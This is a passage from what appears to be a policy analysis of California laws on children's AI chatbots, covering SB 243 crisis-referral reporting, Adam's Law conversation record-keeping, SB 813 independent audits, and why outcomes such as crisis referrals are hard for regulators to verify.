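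Outcomes matter most and are the hardest to verify. From July 2027, SB 243 will require operators to report how many crisis referrals they made in the previous year. If an operator's count rises from 10,000 to 15,000, it may have more users, more users in crisis or a better filter, and the state could not tell which from the count alone. The state would also need to know how many users should have received a referral, which requires someone to review a sample of conversations. Adam's Law will help with individual cases. After certain alerts or known injuries, operators must keep records of conversations showing serious self-harm, or a risk of it, for at least three years. A court could use such a record to examine what the chatbot said, but not to establish what the child would have done without the chatbot.

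Because controls are easy to check, regulators have a reason to prefer duties on operators, even for harms that begin in training. Another new California law, SB 813, could make models easier to check. CIO Dive reports that it sets out how independent organisations can assess both AI systems and models for compliance with state law. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst quoted by MLex (2026), expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit". For children's chatbots, however, assessors can only check a model against existing duties, and Adam's Law places no duties on the supplier of a rented model.
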